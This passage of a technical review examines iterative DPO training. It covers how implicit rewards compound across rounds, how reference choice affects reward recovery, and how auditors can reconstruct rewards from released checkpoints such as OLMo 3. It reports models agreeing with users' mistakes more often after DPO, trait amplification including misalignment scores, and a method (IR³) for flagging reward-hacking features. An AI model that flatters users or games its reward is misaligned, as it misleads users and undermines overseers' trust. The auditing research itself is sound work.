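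When training continued from the previous model, lucky and bliss grew over the cycles, in some runs to an extreme. Lucky grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. When each cycle restarted, the lucky and misanthropy scores stayed near the initial model's, except when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset in each cycle. Even then, the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

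Coherence stayed fairly high in most of the lucky runs that amplified. It fell sharply in three runs that combined weaker penalties with larger datasets: 120 pairs at β = 0.025, and 160 pairs at β = 0.025 and 0.05. The coherence score also understated some damage. In a representative DPO run, average sentence length collapsed by the fourth cycle, but the score fell only a little.

Under supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, which imitates the previous model's outputs without comparing them to anything, traits usually persisted or faded. When the models trained on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. When the team repeated the chat experiments with new random seeds, 43 of 170 runs amplified it if they kept the original seeded model, and 1 of 170 did if they retrained that model too. Where a trait did grow, the text often broke down, and one "lucky" model ended up writing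 little except emojis.

#### What the formulas predict for the two arms

In the DPO experiments, the policies that write the responses determine the reward. If one policy writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the reward is the log-ratio of the first policy to the second. (This derivation and the table below do not come from the paper.) If L is the log-ratio of one cycle's model to the initial model, the next cycle's reward is also L. An exact cycle adds L/β to the log-ratio if training continues from the previous model as reference, and replaces it with L/β if the reference is the initial model. Since β was always below 1, exact training would have amplified the trait in both arms, by a factor of at least 2.5 per cycle.

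The restarted arm did not do this, so its cycles must have ended well short of their optimum. That is plausible, since 160 pairs in batches of two make only 80 training steps. Suppose each cycle closes a fraction s of the distance between the implicit reward and the reward in the data. The table shows the factor by which L changes per cycle, with numbers for β = 0.1.

| Training starts from | Reference | Factor per cycle | Exact (s = 1) | s = 0.05 |
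|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | Previous model | 1 + s/β | 11 | 1.50 |
| Previous model | Initial model | 1 + s/β − s | 10 | 1.45 |
| Initial model | Previous model | s + s/β | 11 | 0.55 |
| Initial model | Initial model | s/β | 10 | 0.50 |

The first and last rows are the two arms that Roe and colleagues ran. With s = 0.05, the trait grows by half in each cycle when training continues and shrinks by half when training restarts, which matches the direction of their results. The one exception also fits, because a constant learning rate and more data would increase s, but the model doesn't explain why the growth stopped.

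The initialisation and the reference changed together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them made the difference. The control in the second row would separate them by continuing from the previous model's weights but keeping the initial model as the reference. According to the table, this run should amplify the trait almost as much as the first arm did, because inherited weights preserve the progress of earlier cycles and the reference hardly matters this far from the optimum. If the trait stopped growing instead, the moving reference would be the cause. The third row would complete the comparison. The fraction s also depends on β, the learning rate and the optimiser, so we can't use the factors in the table to predict how amplification varies across the β sweep.

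The team did train one model repeatedly on its own documents, without DPO and without restarting, and found no amplification. This doesn't replace the missing control, because a model that perfectly imitates its previous version only reproduces it, so L would stay the same wherever training started. Supervised training on a model's own outputs lacks the contrast with the initial model that rewards the trait in DPO.

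The reward in the DPO result therefore changes from cycle to cycle. It is the trait as the latest model expresses it, so it grows with the trait, as in the doubling rule for self-scored rounds. Roe and colleagues also took the rejected responses from the model two cycles back instead of the initial model, and lucky still grew reliably. In that setup, the reward is only the most recent change. If s is smaller than β, each change is smaller than the last and the trait eventually levels off. This leveling off is hard to distinguish from compounding growth that has hit the ceiling when the trait score is capped at 100, but the log-ratios could show the difference.

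### One correctness reward, several rounds

Mathematics problems with known answers let a trainer use the same reward in every round. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B Chat for four rounds on about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions per problem. The team paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that didn't, and used the previous round's model as both the starting point and the reference, with β = 0.1. A second term in the loss directly raised the probability of the correct solutions.

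| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new GSM8K problems (%) | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| Odds of a correct answer, relative to the previous round | – | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.03 |

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an exact round at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a correct answer to each prompt by e^10, or about 22,000. The measured gains are far smaller, and they shrink across rounds. Accuracy on new problems depends on how well the training generalises, so it doesn't measure the tilt directly. But the tilt itself may also fade, because the procedure discards problems for which the model produced no wrong solution, so a training problem stops contributing reward once the model reliably solves it. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature in the last two rounds to try to get enough wrong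 solutions.

Two rounds reached 78.0%, compared with 74.8% for a single round with twice as many pairs, so more data alone did not account for the second round's benefit. The second round differed in its starting weights, its reference and the source of its responses, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reference. Without the extra loss term, the first round reached only 61.8%, so much of the change in the policy came from a term that the inversion formula leaves out when it is used to recover a reward.

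Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a similar plateau with more rounds in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 problems, again pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2%, and performance had nearly converged after three rounds. Performance improved further when the team then raised the sampling temperature to get more varied solutions. Response length stayed fairly stable throughout.

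In their paper, the DPO loss uses the base model as the reference. If every round used that reference, exact training would count the correctness reward only once, no matter how many rounds followed, so the formulas predict that accuracy would plateau. But Pang and colleagues also reached a plateau with a reference that moved every round. An auditor therefore can't tell from the shape of an accuracy curve whether a trainer kept the reference fixed or moved it.

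In a separate experiment, Tu and colleagues trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B for three rounds and changed the reward between rounds. The reward came from a model that scores individual steps of a solution, which they retrained each time on new solutions labelled by DeepSeek-V3, a larger language model. Average accuracy on four sets of problems rose from 62.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third, and the reward model also got better at finding wrong steps. Part of the gain might have come from applying the first reward three times, and a run that kept the first reward model for all three rounds would show how much.

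#### Fixed and moving references compared

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) makes the comparison that these studies lack, testing both reference rules in iterative training on mathematics. One version kept the starting model as the reference, while the other updated the reference each round to the previous round's model. Updating the reference produced a much better final model, but the variety of its solutions fell rapidly. To counter that, the team tried mixing 20 solutions from the current model with 10 from the previous one.

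If the rounds shared one correctness reward, the formulas predict both effects, because only the moving reference lets each round add to the tilt. In the study, each round also improved the model less with a penalty of 0.5 than with 0.1, as the formulas predict.

A moving reference could also outperform a fixed one because it restores the fading gradient discussed earlier. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* argues that the gradient fades when preferred responses are extremely rare under a fixed reference. On this account, training is slow with a fixed reference, and a moving one can do better without counting any reward twice.

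Longer training with the fixed reference could distinguish the two explanations, if the labels are noisy enough for a finite optimum to exist. If the model's accuracy caught up, the fading gradient would be the better explanation. If it levelled off at a lower value, the model would have reached the optimum for the fixed reference, and dividing β by the number of rounds should then close most of the gap.

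### Longer responses in every round

Response length shows how a small preference can build up. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds. Each round used the latest model as the reference, and a fixed 34-billion-parameter reward model labelled the responses. The responses came from a public dataset in the first round and from the model itself in later rounds.

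The standard loss made responses much longer. By the third round they averaged about 5,600 characters on AlpacaEval 2, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. The model beat GPT-4 Preview in 57.6% of comparisons, but only 45.5% after correcting for length. Many of the long answers contained meaningless repetition.

The remedy is a length penalty that adds α times the length difference between the chosen and rejected responses to the margin inside the DPO loss. When the chosen response is longer, a smaller log-ratio gap is then enough to fit the same preference. With α = 0.02 per token, a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one lowers the required β-scaled gap by 2. The team applied the penalty only in the second and third rounds.

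| With the length penalty | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 17.7 | 29.4 | 42.1 | 50.5 |
| Average response length | 1,376 | 2,058 | 1,938 | 2,045 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 72.0 | 73.7 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

Length stayed nearly constant while the win rate kept rising, so the gains did not depend on longer answers. GSM8K accuracy fell, so the penalty didn't prevent other side effects. In each penalised round, the log-ratio reflects the reward model's score minus the length penalty, and if each round were solved exactly, the total would include both. The team also chose β separately for each round from 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. If the chosen values differed, the final log-ratio isn't proportional to the cumulative reward.

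The same study trained a model with ordinary DPO for three passes over the first dataset and found no significant gain after the first pass. New rounds brought large gains. This fits the prediction that a model has little left to learn from a second pass with a fixed reference, but the new rounds changed the responses as well as the reference, so the change in reference may not explain all of the gains.

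Responses could be growing longer because the fixed reward model slightly favours long answers and every round adds that preference again. DPO itself could also be lengthening responses more than the labels justify, repeating the error each round. Scoring long and short answers of similar quality with the reward model would help to distinguish these causes. If the scores were equal but each round's log-ratios still favoured the longer answers, the training method would be at fault. The penalty would suppress the growth in either case, so its success doesn't identify the cause.

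### Errors passed on through the reference

Fu and Xue's noisy-label runs give the best evidence for inherited error. With 10% of labels swapped, the average score from the reward model that labelled the second and third rounds rose from 0.582 to 0.613 in the first round and 0.621 in the second, then fell to 0.589 in the third. On prompts from a different dataset, the win rate against the starting model also fell in the third round, from 57.4% to 51.1%.

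Repeated exact tilts by one reward can never lower the average of that reward. Randomly swapping a minority of labels doesn't change this by itself. If a judge always picks the higher-scoring response and the trainer swaps a fraction p of the labels, the best-fitting implicit reward gap for a pair is log((1 − p)/p), which is 2.2 at 10% and 0.85 at 30%. The swaps therefore weaken each round's implicit reward on average, but it still favours the better response. The decline must come from training errors, such as learning the particular labels that happened to be swapped or shifting probability to responses outside the data.

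It is less certain whether those errors carried over from earlier rounds or arose in the third. Two extra runs could settle this. One would start the third round from the policy trained on clean labels and train it on noisy ones, and the other would start from the policy trained on noisy labels and train it on clean ones. If the reference carries the damage forward, clean labels in the third round should not fully repair the policy previously trained on noisy ones. If the damage arises within the round, the policy previously trained on clean labels should get worse as soon as it is trained on noisy ones.

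The merging experiments offer indirect support for inherited error. The third-round win rate was 59.7% with the latest model as reference, 63.7% with a simple average of the models so far, and 68.4% with an average that used learned weights. The entropy coefficient controls how evenly those weights are spread. At zero, nearly all the weight went to a single model, and the win rate was 63.0%. At the highest value tested, the weights were almost equal, and the win rate was 64.8%. Choosing good models from the run's history therefore seems to matter, as one would expect if some references contained more error than others. But a merged reference also strengthens the effective penalty, so a run with the latest model as reference and a higher β would be a useful control.

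#### Oscillation without error

With 30% of labels swapped, Fu and Xue saw strong oscillations in the difference between the rewards of chosen and rejected responses, which they attribute to biased references. If the rewards come from standard DPO logging, they measure the policy against the current reference and restart from zero whenever that reference changes. In that case, the curves can't show whether the total log-ratio from the starting model reversed. Computing that total for the same responses after every round would show whether it did.

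Oscillation can also occur when every round is solved exactly. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse repeated rounds of IPO, whose optimum reweights the reference by each response's average win rate against the sampled responses. They prove that when the reference moves far each round and most samples come from the current policy, the policy can oscillate indefinitely if the judge's preferences form a cycle. If the preferences are instead strongly transitive, meaning that a response beats distant rivals at least as often as close ones, the policy can collapse onto extreme solutions. They prove similar results for DPO and identify training settings that guarantee stability.

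Cyclic preferences can change the reward even when the judge stays the same, as in the rock, paper, scissors example. They probably don't explain Fu and Xue's oscillations, because their reward model gives each response a single score. Its preferences therefore can't form a cycle, and random swaps don't create one on average. Cycles are a more plausible explanation when a judge compares responses directly, as in SPPO. An auditor could check for them by having the judge compare every pair in a small set of responses.

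### The missing measurement

No published study appears to compute both the per-round and the final log-ratios for a real run, or to compare the accuracy of implicit rewards measured against different references from the same run. The closest work is *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), which studies how well implicit rewards generalise and also runs iterative DPO. It obtains a reward before the first iterative round and uses it to score eight responses per prompt in every round, so the specified reward stays constant.

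Accuracy alone would not detect accumulation. It measures how often a reward ranks the better response of a pair first, so multiplying every reward by three leaves it unchanged. If three exact rounds used the same reward, the third model's log-ratio to the starting model would be as accurate as the first model's, but the gaps between paired responses would be three times as large. Validation accuracy also varied little in the paper's tuning runs, staying between 78.1% and 80.5% across two values of β, two learning rates and one to three epochs.

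A direct test would score one fixed set of responses with every checkpoint and every judge from a run, then compare the β-scaled log-ratios with the judges' scores within each prompt. The log-ratios would follow the same scores in every round if the reward repeated, or each round's own judge if it changed. If an error were inherited, the log-ratios would depart from the judge's scores in one round, and the error would remain in the final log-ratio because later rounds did not reverse it.

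## What can be reconstructed from released checkpoints?

Outsiders rarely have all the inputs to the formulas. A developer may publish only the final model, or leave β and the reference model out of the documentation. The table shows what an auditor can recover with different levels of access. Its entries hold if every round reached its optimum and, except in the last row, the trainer used hard updates. In every case, the auditor recovers only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

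| The auditor has | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Final model only | How the final policy ranks responses | Any reward, since a response may be likely only because the starting model favoured it |
| Final and starting models | The sum of the rounds' rewards, each divided by its β. If β was constant, this is the cumulative reward up to scale | The cumulative reward if β changed; what each round rewarded |
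| Models from the end of every round, without β | Each round's reward up to scale, including reversals | The relative size of different rounds' rewards; the cumulative reward, unless β was constant |
| Models from the end of every round, with β | Each round's reward and the cumulative reward, in the trainer's units | The separate parts of a combined reward, such as helpfulness and length |
| Final and starting models, after soft updates whose path nobody saved | The net change in the policy | Each round's reward; in general, the cumulative reward |

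The final model can be enough to reconstruct the implicit reward if training never used a reference model. *SimPO* (2024) introduced such a method, whose implicit reward is β times the response's average log-probability per token.

If β isn't reported, a published loss curve isn't enough to recover it. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that the DPO loss depends on β and the log-ratio gap only through their product, so runs whose policies differ several-fold in KL can have the same loss. An auditor who also has the preference pairs can narrow down β, although this step is not from the paper. The auditor can use the two checkpoints to compute the log-ratio gap for every pair, then look for the β at which those gaps reproduce the reported loss. At most two values fit, because the average loss is a convex function of β.

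Reward is hardest to reconstruct when the reference is updated softly. Under the idealised update analysed earlier, an auditor who also had the last reference could recover the cumulative reward. But TR-DPO's soft-updated reference follows the policy so closely that comparing the final policy with its last reference would reveal little beyond the last few updates.

If the data and code are public, an auditor can rerun the training and save checkpoints along the way. This gives a training path comparable to the original, but not the original itself. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the post-training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and saved a DPO checkpoint every 500 updates.

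### Choosing the wrong reference

Suppose a trainer applied the rewards 0, 1 and 2 in two exact rounds at β = 1, with the usual starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that the pretrained model had given A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, so supervised fine-tuning made B six times as likely. The table shows the rewards an auditor would read from the final model with four different references.

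| Reference used | B relative to A | C relative to A | What the reading contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.00 | 4.00 | Both rounds |
| Model from the end of round 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | Round 2 only |
| Pretrained model | 3.97 | 3.62 | Both rounds and supervised fine-tuning |
| A constant | 1.49 | 3.08 | Both rounds and the starting model's own preferences |

Using a later model as the starting model leaves the earlier rounds out of the recovered reward. The result is still correct for the remaining rounds, but presenting it as the total is an error. This mistake is easy to make when the starting model is a released chat model that another organisation has already trained on preferences.

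Using the pretrained model ranks B above C in the example, although both rounds rewarded C more. Supervised fine-tuning imitates example answers and has no specified reward or β, so its effect should not be counted in the total. The effect can also grow with answer length. If fine-tuning raised the log-probability of every token by 0.1, a 300-token answer would gain 20 more in total log-probability than a 100-token one.

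*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to treat supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training separately. The researchers tracked patterns of internal activity associated with repetition and sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning substantially changed those patterns, while reward-based training mostly changed how much the model used existing ones. They did not measure log-ratios, so this is only indirect evidence.

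Some audits replace a missing reference with a constant. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tests reward models on altered prompts and responses, sets π_ref to 1. The score is then the policy's own log-probability, which mixes the reward with how likely the response already was under the reference model. It also penalises length heavily. If a typical token has a probability of 60%, a 400-token answer scores about 100 lower than a 200-token one, while a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1 changes the score by only 10.

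*RM-Bench* (2024) measured how much accuracy DPO models lose in scoring responses when the reference model is dropped. It used four versions of Tulu 2 13B, each trained with DPO on a different preference dataset, and compared them with separate reward models trained on the same data. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each method scored the better response higher. Guessing would give 50%.

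| Preference dataset | DPO with reference | DPO without reference | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 54.4 | 60.1 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 53.6 | 56.9 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 44.6 | 54.1 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5 | 47.8 | 52.2 |

*RewardBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, also found that removing the reference lowered the average score of each of the 14 DPO models it lists, by 4.5 to 18 points. The largest drops were on safety questions, while reasoning scores mostly stayed level or rose.

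Using the wrong reference model can give worse results than using none. When *RewardBench* substituted a similar but different base model, performance dropped to about the level of random guessing, whereas the reference-free scores were between 60 and 67. *RewardBench* also notes that some developers do not document the reference, as with the Qwen chat models. Three Qwen models gained 25 to 36 points on the chat questions when the reference was removed, possibly because *RewardBench* had chosen the wrong one for them.

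However, high accuracy without a reference doesn't show that the recovered reward reflects only the reward training. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained an implicit reward to score the steps of a solution and found that dropping the reference did not consistently hurt performance. The reference, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was already good at picking the best of several solutions, so leaving its preferences in the score did little harm to selection. But an auditor would have wrongly attributed those preferences to the reward training.

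### Reconstructing the reward from samples

IR³, a method by Beigi and colleagues, is designed for auditors who can sample from two models but cannot see their probabilities. Its network of about 98 million parameters scores five responses to each prompt, one from the aligned model π_E and four from the baseline π_0, and learns to pick out the aligned model's response.

The best possible score follows from Bayes' rule. If exactly one of the five responses came from π_E, the probability that it was response i is

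[ π_E(y_i|x) / π_0(y_i|x) ] / Σ_j [ π_E(y_j|x) / π_0(y_j|x) ]

The network exponentiates and normalises its scores to get probabilities, so the loss is lowest when each score equals log(π_E/π_0) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. IR³ therefore estimates the log-ratio between the two models, which gives the reward divided by β.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with five known reward models. Their introduction gives rank correlations of at least 0.89 and win rates within two points of 50%, the figures cited earlier, but their results tables show a wider range. Rank correlations between the reconstructed and true rewards ran from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs. Policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with the original aligned models. With 5,000 contrastive examples instead of 50,000, the best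 rank correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

In one comparison, a policy trained on the reconstructed reward achieved 94% of the aligned model's gain in average true reward over the baseline. The baseline scored 2.15, the aligned model 4.55 and the new policy 4.41. The new policy still differed from the aligned model, however, and by the paper's figures its KL divergence from that model was about half the baseline's.

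IR³ then splits the network's score into a sum of interpretable features and flags the suspicious ones using examples of known reward hacking. The flagged features ranked a hacked response above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this step needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like.

The contrasts provably determine the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This result concerns the log-ratio between two models, regardless of how many rounds or rewards produced it.

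All the experiments compared a fine-tuned model with the same model after one stage of reinforcement learning. For a model trained in several rounds, each optimised exactly, the network's ideal score would be the sum of the rounds' rewards, each divided by that round's β. In the earlier example where β changed from 0.1 to 0.5, this score would be the same for A and B, although B has a lower cumulative reward. Splitting the score into features wouldn't help, because if one round rewarded a feature and another penalised it, the two effects can cancel out before IR³ receives any samples.

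With samples from every round's model, an auditor could train one network for each pair of consecutive models. This would separate the rounds and should also make estimation easier, because neighbouring models resemble each other more closely than the first and last do. Beigi and colleagues did not test this extension.

### Which model families publish intermediate checkpoints?

Several open model families have a published checkpoint from each stage of post-training. The table draws on the lists in *Represented but misread* (2026) and *Coopshift* (2026), which both compare such stages, and on the account of Tülu 3's training in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.

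| Family | Published models, in training order |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Base, Think-SFT, Instruct-SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final alignment stage |
| Tülu 3 8B | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Zephyr 7B | Base, SFT, DPO |

The released checkpoints come from stages with different objectives, not repeated rounds of the same method. An auditor can use them to separate preference training from the training before and after it, but most model families include only one DPO round, which isn't enough to test how rewards accumulate when the reference model moves. Apertus comes closest, with three stages after supervised fine-tuning, but an auditor would need to know the loss and reference model for each.

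A run such as Wu and colleagues' SPPO would be a better test, because its three rounds use the same method, judge and value of β. An auditor who had the starting model and the model from the end of each round could compare each round's log-ratios with the judge's win rates.

Names alone don't show which model was trained from which. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that OLMo 3's Instruct-SFT model started from Think-SFT, not directly from the base model. OLMo 3 also has six "RL-Zero" models, each trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. These are parallel branches, so adding their log-ratios would be meaningless. *Coopshift* found a similar problem in InternLM2, whose SFT model started from InternLM2-Base, not from the separately released InternLM2-7B, which had received additional pretraining.

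### Auditing OLMo 3 step by step

OLMo 3 Instruct is a good candidate for an audit because its developers published the model before and after DPO. The auditor should not assume the standard DPO loss, however. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained the SFT version of the earlier OLMo 2 7B on its official preference data with what it calls the OLMo setting, in which the loss divides each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens. That run used β = 5 and the initial policy as the reference. If OLMo 3 used the same loss, the implicit reward is

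(β/|y|) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where |y| is the length. An auditor could proceed as follows.

1. Look up each stage's parent model, reference, loss and β in the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), and the model cards.
2. Choose a few hundred prompts and fix several responses to each. Include samples from every checkpoint, so that the set covers responses that became common during training, and add pairs written to test particular behaviours.
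3. Compute the log-probability of every response under every checkpoint, using the same prompt format and tokens throughout.
4. Subtract each checkpoint's log-probabilities from those of the next checkpoint.
5. For the DPO stage, multiply by β, and divide by response length if the loss did so. Then subtract the prompt's average from each score to remove the prompt-only term.
6. Compare the stages, or apply the one-reward test if several rounds used the same kind of loss. Resample the prompts to estimate the uncertainty.

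Averaging over many responses of the same kind is safer than relying on one, because the log-ratio of a rare response can be far off even after a nearly exact round. The Instruct models are also easier to audit than the Think models, which write a reasoning trace before answering. Computing the probability of a Think model's answer alone would require summing over every possible trace, so the auditor would have to score the trace and the answer together.

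The hypothetical numbers below are for an answer that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it, using the length-normalised loss with β = 5.

| | Agreeing answer | Correcting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 100 | 200 |
| Log-probability after SFT | −80 | −150 |
| Log-probability after DPO | −60 | −130 |
| Log-probability after RLVR | −58 | −133 |
| DPO log-ratio | 20 | 20 |
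| DPO implicit reward | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Change during RLVR | +2 | −3 |

The DPO log-ratios are equal, but the implicit reward is 0.5 higher for agreement, which corresponds to a 62% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. An auditor using the standard formula would miss this. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, scores Tülu 3's DPO model by its summed log-ratio to the SFT model. This score is correct up to scale for standard DPO, but it can misrank responses of different lengths if training used the length-normalised loss.

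Log-ratios from the RLVR stage can't be converted into rewards. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that OLMo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so there is no β to multiply by. Without a penalty, the optimum would put all the probability on the highest-reward responses, so the size of a log-ratio depends largely on when training stopped. The auditor can still report that agreement gained another 5 in log-probability relative to correction.

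Behavioural results provide a check on the audit. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often OLMo 3 7B wrongly agrees with users after each training stage. The rate more than doubled after DPO and remained high after RLVR. If the audit works, it should show agreeing answers gaining relative to correcting ones in the DPO stage and largely keeping that gain afterwards.

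The same study trained separate models on different parts of the DPO data. Training on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less sycophantic agreement than training on pairs built with a fixed heuristic. This difference can't be measured from the released checkpoints, because the developers used both kinds of pairs in the same stage.
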